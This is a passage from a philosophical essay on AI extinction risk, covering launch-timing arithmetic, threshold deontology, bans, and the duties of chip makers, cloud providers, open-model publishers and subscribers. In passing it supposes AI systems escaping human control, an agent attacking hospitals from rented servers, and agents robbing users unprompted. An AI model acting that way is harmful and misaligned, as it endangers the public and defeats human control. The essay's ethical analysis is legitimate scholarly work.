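With a multiplier of 10, Scott Aaronson's willingness to accept a 2% chance of extinction makes sense only if the baseline risk is above 20%. Accepting a 5% chance would make sense only with a baseline of about 53%. Few people think that asteroids, pandemics and wars are that likely to kill everyone. A developer could reach such figures by including the danger from its rivals' systems, but then it is relying on the competition defence.

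### Deaths that AI might prevent

Bostrom's paper on the timing of superintelligence includes ordinary deaths in the baseline, so everyone now alive will eventually die even if superintelligence is never built. About 170,000 people already die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. Bostrom therefore compares life expectancy with and without superintelligence. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence works, he assumes that medicine will lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it increases life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so x can be as high as 97%.

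A multiplier makes little difference to this result. If each year of life that AI destroys counts ten times as much as a year it adds, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 77%, and even a multiplier of 100 lowers it only to 25%. The assumption about medicine matters much more. If a successful launch gave people an average of 60 more years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 33% without a multiplier, about 5% with a multiplier of 10, and 0.5% with a multiplier of 100.

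Most of the paper is about when to launch rather than whether to. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but people die in the meantime. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best choice under Bostrom's basic formula is to wait almost nine years and launch at a risk of about 32%. People who care less about the distant future, or who dislike gambling with their lives, should generally wait longer. Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after a system is ready, because researchers can then study the system itself. He advises building the system quickly and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before deploying it fully, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." So even under Bostrom's models, it is often a mistake for a company to release a superintelligent system as soon as it has one.

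The basic model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. To match a life expectancy of 40 years, Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8% of the world's population a year, because most people alive today are not yet old. About a third as many people would therefore die during a one-year delay as the model implies.

In his paper, Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive now. He wrote in an online discussion of the paper that he would not endorse this stance all things considered, though it might be one part of a more plausible view. He doesn't offer his results as a policy, so a developer that cites the paper in its defence needs a further argument that launching is permissible.

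### Killing people and failing to cure them

Developers who hold back at most allow a cancer patient to die, whereas they do harm if their system kills her. The economics writer Nicholas Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks this difference is unimportant because extinction merely reshuffles deaths that were going to happen anyway. But a murder victim was also going to die anyway, and her murderer still wrongs her by taking the years she had left. A developer whose system kills the cancer patient wrongs her in the same way.

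Decker also argues that people who believe in constraints can't consistently object to AI, since they risk killing someone when they drive to work. Once they argue about the numbers, he says, they have become consequentialists. That doesn't follow, because someone who uses a multiplier of 10 cares about numbers but still thinks that killing is much harder to justify than failing to save.

Since the multiplier alone does not defeat Bostrom's argument, someone who accepts the doctrine might ask whether all 1,400 years belong in B. Alexander's distinction between averting horrors and making people quite well off helps here. A fatal stroke at 50 is a horror, while dying before one's thousandth birthday seems more like missing a very large benefit. Bostrom would object that we undervalue life after 70 only because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which better medicine could prevent.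 He may be right that a healthy person of 90 has as much reason to go on living as anyone else. But it still seems harder to justify killing a woman of 30 to give other people a tenth century of life than to save them from dying at 50.

In Foot's example of the deadly fumes, one person dies so that others can have a medicine. Bostrom's gamble is different, because the people who might die are also the people who might benefit. The essay *the best argument against deontology is about suitcases* discusses a case of this kind, in which a trolley is about to kill two people hidden in suitcases on the track. A third suitcase lies above the track, and pushing it off would kill the person inside and save the other two. Nobody knows who is in which suitcase, so pushing it lowers each person's risk of death from two in three to one in three. Some deontologists would allow this, because they think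 we may break a constraint when doing so is in everyone's interest, given what we know.

If they are right, a gamble on AI might be permissible without passing any threshold. But the gamble would have to be in everyone's interest, and a healthy child, unlike an old man with heart disease, can probably wait for a safer system. Most people alive today can also tell us what they want, which the people in the suitcases can't do.

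### Is a ban more than allowing harm?

A company that shelves its own system only allows patients to die. A government that bans such systems stops other people from trying to cure those patients, which looks worse. The essay *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* discusses a similar puzzle from the philosopher Jeff McMahan. In it, your financial adviser wrongly thinks that you want to give money to save a stranger's life, and you call and stop him on his way to make the donation. It would be odd to say that you have killed the stranger, presumably because the money is yours. That explanation doesn't cover the ban, because a government doesn't own the research it stops.

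The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a narrow sense of "allowing" in which some people who remove a defence against death only allow the death, such as doctors who disconnect a life-support machine they had attached themselves. A stranger who walked in and switched the machine off would kill the patient. By that standard, a government that seized a working cure on its way to hospitals would do more than allow deaths.

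A ban on dangerous AI is much easier to defend, partly because nobody has the cure yet and partly because of how the company would get it. If a police officer stopped the jeep in Foot's rescue case before it ran over the man trapped on the road, the five people would drown. But the officer wouldn't have wronged them, because they had no right to be saved that way. Similarly, patients have no right to a cure that a company can find only by putting everyone's life at risk. They could complain if the ban also covered safe tools for discovering drugs, since the government would then be blocking a rescue that endangered nobody. And a government that blocks one way of finding a cure should be more willing to pay for research into others.

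Suppose we treat the ban as doing harm anyway. About 62 million people die each year, so a year's delay would cause at most that many deaths, even if AI could have saved everyone from the first day. A 0.8% chance of killing all eight billion of us has about the same expected death toll. If harms on both sides count equally, the delay is therefore worthwhile when it lowers the risk by more than 0.8 percentage points. If the ban only allows the deaths and m is 10, a reduction of 0.08 points is enough. These figures leave out Bostrom's other worries about bans, such as the possibility that governments will exempt military projects or keep a temporary ban in force forever.

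The permission not to help also has limits. According to the encyclopedia, some philosophers think people lose it when the consequences of not helping would be awful enough. If researchers proved that a system was safe and could cure most diseases, a company that withheld it to protect sales of an older product would have no excuse, even though it only allowed people to die.

### What may opponents of AI do?

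If very high stakes can release developers from constraints, they might also release the developers' opponents. Suppose someone believes that killing an engineer would make human extinction less likely by one chance in 100,000. By that estimate, one killing would prevent 80,000 expected deaths, which passes the threshold even if m is 1,000. Anyone with a frightening enough estimate could justify almost anything, so passing the threshold can't be enough to make an act permissible.

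Philosophers who write about war and self-defence usually impose three further conditions. The harm must be necessary, meaning that no less harmful method would work, it must be proportionate to the good it is expected to do, and it must have a reasonable chance of success. Violence against AI companies is not necessary, because opponents can still campaign, sue, publish evidence and lobby for laws and treaties. It would also be very unlikely to succeed, because the company would replace any engineer who was harmed, and its competitors, some of them abroad, would carry on.

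Violence might well make a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom's list of ways a campaign for a pause could go wrong includes supporters becoming radicalised or violent, and opinion becoming so polarised that institutions can no longer pass sensible safety rules. If violence does make catastrophe more likely, B is negative, and the attack would not save the 80,000 lives the attacker hoped to save. An attacker might reply that the constraint doesn't protect the engineers because they are not innocent, but even force against a guilty person has to be necessary and have some chance of working. Many people at these companies also work on making AI safer.

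Leading advocates of a halt want governments to impose it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence built any time soon would almost certainly kill everyone, call for a worldwide ban by treaty. PauseAI, a campaign group, commits its volunteers to non-violence. Yudkowsky has publicly opposed violence by individuals, partly because it would not stop AI, but he argued in 2023 that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that defied an international ban. Such a grave use of force would have to meet the same three conditions. But governments acting under a published treaty can send inspectors, give warnings and let other countries examine the evidence before anyone gets hurt, whereas a lone attacker answers to nobody and may be wrong.

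Smaller breaches are easier to justify, as the sliding scale implies. Suppose an employee breaks a confidentiality agreement to tell a regulator that her company hid a failed safety test. She does little harm, the regulator can act on what she says, and it may have no other way to find out. Protesters who block a company's gate for an hour also do little harm, though it is less clear that they achieve anything.

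Developers who appeal to high stakes should have to meet the same conditions. If less powerful systems could find most of the cures without any danger of escaping control, the dangerous system isn't necessary. The chance of success also matters, because a system that people can control might still fail to cure ageing, or its cures might reach only the rich.

### Where does the threshold lie?

Alexander's main objection to threshold deontology is that any particular threshold is arbitrary. It is hard to see why torturing an innocent person should become permissible to save 1,000 lives and not 900 or 2,000. He also describes a consequence that seems absurd. If the threshold is 1,000 and 999 people are in danger, dragging one more person into danger would make it permissible to kill an innocent person to save all 1,000.

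An AI company could do something similar without meaning to. By speeding up the race, it makes its rivals' systems more dangerous, and it can then count that danger among the harms its own system would avert. A threshold deontologist could answer that nobody may count a danger towards the threshold if they wrongly helped to create it. This deals with both cases, but the added rule needs a defence.

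In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), Moore answers the charge that thresholds are an arbitrary addition to deontology. He argues that the most stringent duty always prevails. The duty not to kill is more stringent than the duty to save a few people, but above the threshold, the duty to save a great many people is more stringent still. So a deontologist who accepts a threshold is only applying the method she already uses in ordinary cases. Moore recognises that "stringency" needs a definition that doesn't assume the answer. His reply explains why there could be a threshold, but it doesn't give a value for m.

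We may not need an exact value. Some men are plainly bald, even though nobody can say which lost hair made them so. Similarly, a better search engine plainly doesn't justify a 10% chance of killing everyone, whatever the right multiplier is. Another worry is that a sliding-scale threshold gives the same verdicts as a form of consequentialism that attaches extra weight to what an agent does herself. That may trouble a philosopher who wants to keep the two theories distinct, but it makes little difference to premise 1, since killing would still be harder to justify than letting die.

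Uncertainty about the risk is a more serious problem for developers. Estimates of the chance that AI will cause extinction or a comparable disaster run from about 0.4% to 10% or more. If m is 10, a developer's chance of saving everyone must be more than ten times the risk. That means more than 4% if the risk is 0.4%, but more than 100%, which is impossible, if the risk is 10%. So whether a launch is justified could depend on which respectable estimate is used.

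Sergio Tenenbaum, in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, rejects multiplying values by probabilities in this way. He argues that someone who cannot know whether an act is in her power has different actions available to her, not discounted versions of the same ones. A developer can't choose to save everyone, only to run a system that might save them or might kill them, and a justification for saving everyone may not justify running that system. Intuitions about trolley cases are a poor guide to such gambles because experimenters have tended to ask about cases where the deaths and rescues are certain. Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues criticise this simplification in *Trolley Problems Reimagined*.

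Even if multiplying is the right method, a developer shouldn't use its own most favourable estimate. Because it is proposing to break the constraint, it should have to show that the benefits pass the threshold on any estimate that the people at risk could reasonably hold. It will often do better to wait for evidence. Suppose two years of testing could reveal whether a system's risk was nearer 0.4% or 10%. Even if AI could have prevented every death in that time, waiting would mean about 124 million more deaths, compared with 800 million expected deaths from launching a system with a 10% risk.

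## Do chip makers, cloud providers and releasers of open models do harm or enable it?

Most frontier developers buy their chips from other companies and rent much of their computing power. If one of their systems kills people, the suppliers will have helped make the deaths possible, although they neither trained the system nor set it running. A company that publishes an open-weight model is in a similar position when a stranger turns it into a weapon. The argument about AI doesn't clearly cover any of these companies, because premise 2 is about building a dangerous system and premise 3 is about failing to prevent the danger.

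Foot would probably say that these companies enable harm, which she counts as a way of allowing it. If so, the companies could offer the same excuses as the rich donor. Philosophers disagree about whether enabling is a way of allowing, and they mostly argue about it using cases in which someone removes a barrier.

### Nets and respirators

A person leaps from a burning building. A firefighter puts a self-standing net underneath and runs off to help elsewhere, but an enemy of the falling person pulls the net away, and she dies. Most people would say that the enemy killed her, although he never touched her and she was in danger before he arrived. In another case, a doctor has just connected a patient to a respirator when five more patients arrive who will all die unless they can use it. If he unplugs the first patient to save the five, he seems only to let her die, although he, like the enemy,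 removes the one thing protecting someone from death.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts responses to such cases into four groups. Quinn and Bennett treat all of the cases as doing harm, because the death results from something the agent does, not something he fails to do. This is much more plausible for the enemy than for the doctor. Applied to suppliers, the same reasoning would seem to imply that a shop does harm whenever a customer stabs someone with a knife it sold, since selling is also an action.

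Samuel Rickless holds that removing a barrier only allows harm. He thinks the enemy's malice distorts our reaction to the net case, and that a passer-by who moved the net to catch five other people would only let the first one die. But a hangman who opens the trapdoor under an innocent man also removes a support, and he plainly kills the man. Rickless replies that the man was in no danger until the trapdoor opened, so the hangman starts the harmful sequence. Jonathan Schaffer observes that the trigger in many guns also works by removing a barrier. Rickless could give the same reply, because the victim of a shooting is usually safe until someone fires.

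Jeff McMahan and Woollard think that some of these acts are doings and others allowings. McMahan asks three questions:

1. Did the person who removes the barrier also provide it?
2. Does the barrier sustain itself, or does it need more from that person?
3. Is the barrier already operating?

On his view, removing a barrier merely allows harm if the person removing it also provided it, and it either needs further help from him or is not yet operating. The enemy did not provide the net, so he does harm by removing it. The doctor provided the respirator, which needs continued support, so he only allows the death. Woollard puts more weight on ownership. She thinks that if the barrier belonged to the victim, removing it can be part of the sequence that kills the victim, and not just a background condition.

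McMahan's tests go wrong when the person who provides the barrier also created the danger. Suppose a man keeps a tiger behind an electric fence and has to pay for the current. If he switches the fence off and the tiger kills a neighbour, the tests imply that he merely allowed the death, since the fence was his and needed his continued support. But he also created the danger by keeping the tiger there. A developer that stops monitoring its own dangerous model likewise can't use McMahan's tests to show that it only allows the harm that follows. The tests suit companies that did not create the danger.

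The remaining philosophers put barrier cases in a separate category. Matthew Hanser calls it preventing people from being saved, and thinks it is no harder to justify than allowing harm unless the victim needs resources that do not belong to the agent. Timothy Hall calls it denying people resources, and thinks the verdict depends largely on who has a right to them. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland call it enabling harm. In their account, an enabler's action is relevant to the harm, but no complete causal process runs from the action to the harm.

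A company that sells chips does not remove a barrier, unless we stretch the word to cover a customer's lack of chips. But Barry and Øverland's category of enabling harm is wide enough to include the company. They say that a country enables harm when it sells arms to a regime that terrorises its own people, and they think that knowingly giving others the means to do harm is an especially troubling way to contribute to it.

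### Is enabling a separate category for most people?

*Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm* (Barry, Lindauer and Øverland) tested whether non-philosophers recognise enabling as a third category. In three online experiments, each with 240 Americans, every participant read one of eight stories in which a cart rolls down a hill and injures a man named Tom. In some, John pushes the cart or fails to block it. In others, he removes a rock that would have stopped it, or puts down a rock that keeps Tom from getting out of its way. In half the stories, John knows what will happen and could avoid it without sacrificing anything. In the other half, he does not know and could not be expected to.

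Participants in the first experiment had to call the story a case of either doing harm or allowing harm. When John knew the danger, 83% said he did harm if he pushed the cart, 63% if he removed the rock and 10% if he failed to block the cart. The second experiment added "enabling harm" as a third answer. In the third experiment, participants rated how strongly they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that John should compensate Tom.

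| What John does | Called it enabling (John knew) | Called it enabling (John did not know) | Should compensate (John knew) | Should compensate (John did not know) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes the cart | 13% | 53% | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| Fails to block the cart | 20% | 17% | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| Removes the rock that would stop it | 37% | 63% | 5.9 | 2.5 |
| Puts down a rock that traps Tom | 53% | 77% | 6.0 | 2.6 |

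"Enabling" was the most common answer in both of the new kinds of case. But when John knowingly removed the rock, it led by only one participant, and each percentage in the table comes from only 30 people. Barry and colleagues also have to explain why 53% of participants said John enabled harm when he unknowingly pushed the cart, which philosophers regard as a clear case of doing harm. Some people may have picked the word because it sounded less like an accusation.

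If John knew the danger, participants thought he owed about as much compensation for removing the rock as for pushing the cart. If he did not know, they thought he owed no more for removing the rock than for failing to block the cart. Ignorance lowered the average compensation rating by 3.4 points when he removed the rock, but by only 1.3 points when he pushed the cart. So an enabler's knowledge seems to matter much more to people than the knowledge of someone who does the harm.

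AI suppliers fall between the two versions. A chip maker knows that its customers' work may be dangerous but doesn't know which system will hurt anyone, and refusing to sell could cost it billions of dollars. In most supply, somebody else also decides what to do with the product, an important feature that the stories leave out. Nobody in the stories, except perhaps John, wants Tom to get hurt.

### How much must an enabler give up?

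Barry and Øverland think that a person must give up more to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it. On this view, a chip company that would lose $1 billion by turning away a reckless customer might have to accept the loss, even if an equally rich foundation would not have to spend $1 billion to prevent the same harm. The customer would have to give up more than either, including its whole business if necessary.

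The ordering concerns what people must give up themselves. When the choice is between the interests of other people, enabling seems closer to allowing. A firefighter may move his net from under one person to catch five, but he may not push one person off the roof to save five. If this is right, a supplier can defend itself by citing the patients AI might cure more easily than a developer can, because the supplier is weighing some people's lives against others'. It can't cite its own profits as easily. A chip maker that talks about future cures while selling to anyone who pays is using the cures to excuse what it does for profit.

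Rickless would object that enabling needs no stricter rule than allowing. His best case is the passer-by who moves the net, but that man acts to save lives. If he moved the net to sell it, he would seem much worse than someone who declines to buy a net for a stranger, even if he bore the falling person no ill will. Rickless could answer that the net is not the passer-by's to sell, whereas chips belong to the company that makes them. That is a fair point, but owning a thing doesn't entitle anyone to hand it to a person who will probably kill with it. A supplier's duties should therefore be stricter than a donor's, at least when the supplier knows what the customer is doing.

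### What American courts require

Judges have dealt with many companies whose products helped other people break the law. The leading recent case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). After a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub, one victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google for aiding and abetting the attack. The family alleged that the companies knew ISIS used their platforms to recruit and raise money, and had not done enough to remove the group.

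The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. Aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in a wrong, and the companies had treated ISIS much as they treated billions of other users. Courts consider how much help a defendant gave, how long it gave it, its state of mind and its relation to the wrongdoer. The weaker the evidence of knowledge, the stronger the evidence of assistance must be, and vice versa. The family relied mainly on the companies' failure to act, which the justices called "passive nonfeasance", and could not point to any duty to remove customers who used the service for crime.

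Mexico made a similar claim against seven American gun manufacturers, which it accused of helping rogue dealers to arm drug cartels. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in June 2025 (SCOTUSblog, *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*). The justices had little doubt that some dealers sold guns illegally and that the manufacturers knew it. But Mexico did not identify particular sales, and the guns passed through distributors whom the manufacturers did not control. Justice Kagan wrote that a manufacturer is not an accomplice to every independent retailer it fails to make follow the law (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson*, 2025). Howe's *Justices reject Mexico’s suit* reports that Justice Jackson added that Mexico was blaming the industry for practices that legislatures and voters had chosen not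 to prohibit.

The most recent ruling is *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in March. Cox sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years it received 163,148 notices that people had used particular connections to copy music illegally. It cut off 32 subscribers for this and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills, but it says its warnings and suspensions ended 98% of the copying identified. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion, but the Supreme Court threw out the finding of liability. It held that a provider is liable for its customers' copying only if it encouraged the copying or sold a service tailored to it, and not merely because it knew about the copying and kept providing the service.

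Justice Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win, but thought the majority's rule was far too narrow. She pointed out that it would let Cox sell a connection, without being liable, to a man who announced that his last provider had cut him off after years of piracy. She would also have kept liability for ordinary aiding and abetting, which covers someone who hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot somebody. She thought Cox was not liable even under that rule, because it knew only which connections had been used for piracy, not which person in the house or college had used them.

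The Cox ruling applies to copyright, so it does not decide whether a cloud provider is liable for an AI attack. The general law of aiding and abetting also hardly applies when a system kills people against everyone's wishes, because a supplier that helped a reckless developer would probably not be trying to make the developer act recklessly.

Courts have good reasons for caution, but not all of them apply to moral duties. If knowing about crime in general were enough for liability, a telephone company would be liable for every fraud its customers planned by phone. A moral duty to take care need not lead to damages, so it can be broader than a legal one without bankrupting anyone. A frontier developer is also a very different customer from one of six million households, because its suppliers know its name, roughly how much computing power it has, and what it says about the dangers of its work.

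### Chip makers

Nvidia designs most of the chips for training frontier models. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures them with machines that only the Dutch firm ASML sells. Google trains its models largely on chips of its own design, and AMD and Huawei offer alternatives, but few developers could quickly replace everything they get from Nvidia. The excuse that another seller would step in is therefore weaker for Nvidia than for most suppliers.

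How much a chip maker knows about the use of its chips depends on how they reach the customer. A few developers and cloud companies buy chips in enormous quantities and announce what they are for. Other chips pass through resellers, and in those sales the chip maker's position is much closer to that of the gun manufacturers. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, although it has changed the rules several times. Prosecutors have charged people with smuggling chips there through other countries.

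After selling its chips, a chip maker has little control over how they are used. It may still provide software and repairs, and it could build chips that report roughly where they are, but it normally can't stop a training run. Its causal contribution is hard to state as a single number. The chips perform every calculation, so the system couldn't exist without them. But the same chips can also train a weather model, and it is the developer's choices, not the chips, that explain why one AI system obeys its makers while another escapes.

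A chip maker enables whatever harm its customers do. Most of its duties arise before the sale, because it can do little afterwards. It should find out who will end up using the chips and refuse to supply a developer it knows is running dangerous systems without proper containment. It should also support checks that would let governments find large collections of chips. It doesn't have to stop selling AI chips altogether, since most customers pose no danger of a global catastrophe.

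Obeying export rules is only part of what a supplier owes. The rules exist mainly to protect America's military and technological lead, so they can allow a sale to a careless developer in California and block one to a careful university in Shanghai. And a company that lobbies against every limit on its sales can hardly defend those sales by saying they are legal, because it helped shape the law.

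### Cloud providers

A cloud provider rents out computing power by the hour, so unlike a chip maker, it can stop supplying a customer at any time. Suppose an AI agent is attacking hospitals from rented servers. Until the provider finds out, it enables the attack, much as a landlord enables a burglary planned in one of his flats. If it keeps supplying the servers after it finds out, and the attack would have stopped without them, it sustains the harm, like the developer of a closed model who keeps serving criminals.

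Unlike the doctor who withdraws a respirator that keeps a patient alive, a provider that cuts off the power in such a case stops an attack, and the attacker has no claim to that power. But the provider may not know whether it is looking at an attack, and the servers that run one customer's dangerous agent may also run other customers' medical records systems. So it needs a way to investigate quickly and shut down one customer's work without damaging everyone else's.

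A cloud provider's excuse that its customer would just find another provider is also poor during an attack. A developer that loses its servers might find others within weeks, but that would be too late if the attack would have been over in a day. The excuse is better for long training runs, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the largest providers, compete with one another and with many smaller firms. Even then, a customer cannot rent a large cluster of chips elsewhere overnight.

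Providers often can't see what a customer is computing, and they have good reasons not to look at hospital files or private messages. But they can see how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and who pays, which is more than Cox knew about the person at the keyboard. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed making American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report large training runs that could help malicious hackers. Such checks would give providers the specific knowledge that both the law and most people's moral judgements seem to depend on. A provider that avoids these checks so that it can later say it did not know is not innocent in the way John is when he moves a rock without knowing of any cart.

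Some cloud providers are also much closer to developers than a landlord is to his tenants. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Courts consider a defendant's relation to the wrongdoer, and that relation matters morally too. A company that will share in a system's profits, and helped plan the data centre used to train it, can't reasonably call its contribution routine. It should ask for evidence of containment before training starts and reserve a contractual right to stop the work.

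### Releasers of open models

A company that publishes an open-weight model has usually trained it too. If the model escapes human control on a stranger's computer without anyone intending it, the company is in the same position as any other developer, not that of a mere supplier. The company enables harm, rather than doing it, when a stranger deliberately uses the model to hurt people. This includes cases where the stranger first trains away the model's refusals, which usually takes a tiny fraction of the work of building it.

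The big difference from misuse of a closed model is that nobody can close the stranger's account. Once people have downloaded the file, its publisher cannot monitor them, repair their copies or take the model back, whereas Unruh's poisoner can still hurry home and empty the teapot. A publisher that discovers a lethal flaw can warn people and release a safer version, but anyone who wants the dangerous one will keep it. A publisher's duty to prevent harm it has set in motion is therefore nearly impossible to carry out after release, so the publisher has to take precautions beforehand.

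On release day, the publisher of an open model, like the gun manufacturers, can be almost sure that some users will misuse its product, but it does not know which ones. American law treats such general knowledge as too little for liability. This is sensible for many products, since the supplier can act once it learns about a particular customer, but the publisher of an open model can never act on what it learns later. Its duty to avoid enabling harm must therefore depend on what it can foresee about users as a group, because the duty would never apply if the publisher could always plead that it did not know which user was dangerous.

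How much danger a release adds depends on what people can already get. If an equally capable open model already exists, one more may make little difference. But a company that publishes the most capable open model so far can't justify the release by pointing to equally capable closed models, because their developers can refuse requests and shut out attackers. The best open models have generally trailed the best closed ones by months rather than years. A gap of, say, six months gives people who defend computer networks that long to use the closed models to find and repair weaknesses, and the publisher could lengthen it by waiting.

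### The case for openness

There are still strong reasons to publish models. Outside researchers can examine an open model directly and repeat one another's experiments without asking its maker for permission. In METR's investigation of the July attack, by contrast, OpenAI decided which week of its records the investigators could study. Open models also help users whom a closed company might not serve, such as a hospital that can't send patient records abroad or a university that can't pay for every query. And a company or government can't suddenly withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. People who share Yann LeCun's fear of centralized control may consider this the most important reason.

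A developer could get some of these benefits without releasing the model openly, by giving independent researchers full access to it on the developer's own servers and selling cheap access to universities. Defenders of openness will object that the company would then choose who may criticise it, but an outside body could choose the researchers instead. If the researchers find something lethal, the developer can still fix every copy, which it could not do after an open release.

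The argument that open release keeps power from concentrating is harder to answer. A world in which three companies controlled the only capable AI systems would be dangerous even if the systems always obeyed. But publishing weights spreads power less evenly than it seems to, because running a very large model for millions of users takes many chips, and the same few companies own most of them. It also gives the model to dictators and criminals along with everyone else. If the danger is that a system may escape everyone's control, giving more people a copy does nothing to control it and creates more places from which it could escape.

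The arguments for releasing most of today's open models are probably stronger than the arguments against, because these models cannot do catastrophic damage and people already benefit from them. The balance changes for a model that might help someone kill millions of people or might evade human control. A developer can offer such a model through its own servers for a year, learn how people abuse it, and then decide whether to publish it. Waiting delays some research and keeps the model under one company's control for longer, but publication can't be undone. When the possible harm is catastrophic, a developer has no adequate excuse for publishing a model without first testing what strangers could do with it after removing its safeguards.

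European law makes a similar distinction. The EU's AI Act of 2024 exempts developers of free and open-source general-purpose models from some duties, such as preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. They must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, which it presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models, whether open or closed, must evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect them against theft and hackers, and report serious incidents.

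The limit is a crude measure because a model's size doesn't reliably show how dangerous it is, though regulators can also designate models below the limit. The duty to report incidents achieves less for an open model than for a closed one. If a closed model helps someone make a weapon, its developer can report this to the regulator and block the method the same day. The publisher of an open model can report it too, but people who already have a copy can keep using the method.

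## Do users and customers share the developers' duties?

More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week and over 100 million pay for it, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Their money and attention help OpenAI build its next model. If that model kills people, OpenAI's customers will have played some part in the deaths, and the size of that part will depend on what they used and paid.

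A free user of ChatGPT pays nothing, but she may see advertisements, OpenAI may train on her conversations unless she opts out, and she adds to the user numbers that impress investors. A Plus subscriber pays $20 a month. A large company or a government may pay millions and can negotiate its terms. Like a chip maker, all three at most enable a catastrophe.

A user can do harm through an agent. OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, act without waiting for a prompt and can sign in to the user's website accounts with the user's permission. If a man tells an agent to empty his former wife's bank account, he initiates the theft just as if he had typed her password himself. The constraint against doing harm applies to him directly, however many other customers OpenAI has. If he asks only for help with his taxes and the agent robs her unprompted, he may still have been reckless in what he let it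 do. If he finds out and leaves it running, he sustains the harm.

### One subscription among a hundred million

Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* reports that OpenAI told investors its sales were running at about $50 billion a year at the end of September. An earlier report had said $70 billion. At the lower figure, OpenAI takes in the $240 price of a year of ChatGPT Plus about every 0.15 seconds.

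Anthropic's accounts are more reliable, because it had to file them with the American securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion for the three months to September. About 250 customers had each brought in at least $10 million over the previous year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). A customer spending $10 million a year brings in as much as nearly 42,000 people paying $20 a month, so it can hardly claim, as an ordinary subscriber can, that its business is too small to matter.

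Kagan thinks that people who reason this way usually overlook a small chance of making a big difference. In his example, a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold about 25. Most customers have no effect on his orders, but each has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more birds. On average, then, buying one chicken causes one more to be raised and killed. The size of the crate doesn't change this average, because a larger crate lowers the chance of triggering an order by the same factor as it raises the number of birds ordered.

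AI companies don't buy computing power one subscriber at a time either. If OpenAI bought another block of chips for every million subscriptions, each subscriber would have about a one in a million chance of triggering the purchase. Suppose that OpenAI's work this year adds one percentage point to the chance that everyone dies, and that this risk rises and falls in proportion to its revenue. One point amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and a $240 annual subscription is about one part in 208 million of the revenue. Each subscriber's share would therefore be about 0.4 expected deaths, which help with emails could not justify.

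Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that Kagan has the probability wrong. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. Richard would print 25,000 the next month if he ever sold more than 18,000. The threshold is real, but given his sales record, one more customer has almost no chance of being the one who crosses it, just as one vote almost never decides an election in which one candidate is known to be well ahead. Budolfson thinks that most supply chains contain slack of this kind, which need not be large so long as it is reliable.

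AI companies have enough slack that a cancelled subscription is very unlikely to cancel a training run. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, or some 25 times what it earned in the past year. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Investors are covering the difference. Anthropic also rents some computing power at short notice, though, so not all of its spending is fixed in advance.

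Budolfson is right that we can't assume a subscriber has the average effect. But when the possible harm is this large, an effect well below average could still matter. In the example above, even a thousandth of the average effect would be a 1 in 2,600 chance of killing someone. The figure could be far lower, since both the one point of risk and its link to revenue are invented. Her subscription could even reduce the risk, if her money helps a careful company influence careless ones. Nobody knows enough to tell an ordinary subscriber that her $240 does measurable harm, or that it certainly does none.

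### Helping and taking part

Some philosophers think a person can have a reason to act even if the act makes no difference. Julia Nefsky has argued that an act can help to bring about an outcome if, when the person acts, the outcome might still fail to happen partly because too few people do the same. Suppose a boycott could force a developer to accept outside inspections, but might fail for lack of support. On her view, joining it can help even if one person fewer would not have changed the result. Nefsky's *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* applies this approach to everyday choices, including what we buy.

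Walsh accepts that individuals can contribute in this way but denies that this obliges them to change their behaviour, and places the responsibility on the group. This is too lenient if contributing requires little sacrifice and the harm is enormous. But on Nefsky's account, cancelling a subscription isn't the only way to help, because writing to a representative in support of a treaty may help too. The account gives people a reason to do something about the danger and leaves them considerable choice about what to do.

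In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz bases complicity on participation. He discusses the 1945 bombing of Dresden, in which so many aircraft took part that no single crew made much difference to the firestorm. Kutz argues that each airman was still accountable for it because he intentionally did his part in the raid. Most subscribers differ from the airmen because they intend only to translate a letter or fix a spreadsheet, not to take part in building superintelligence. An enthusiast who pays the same $20 because he wants to fund the first superintelligent system is closer to an airman.

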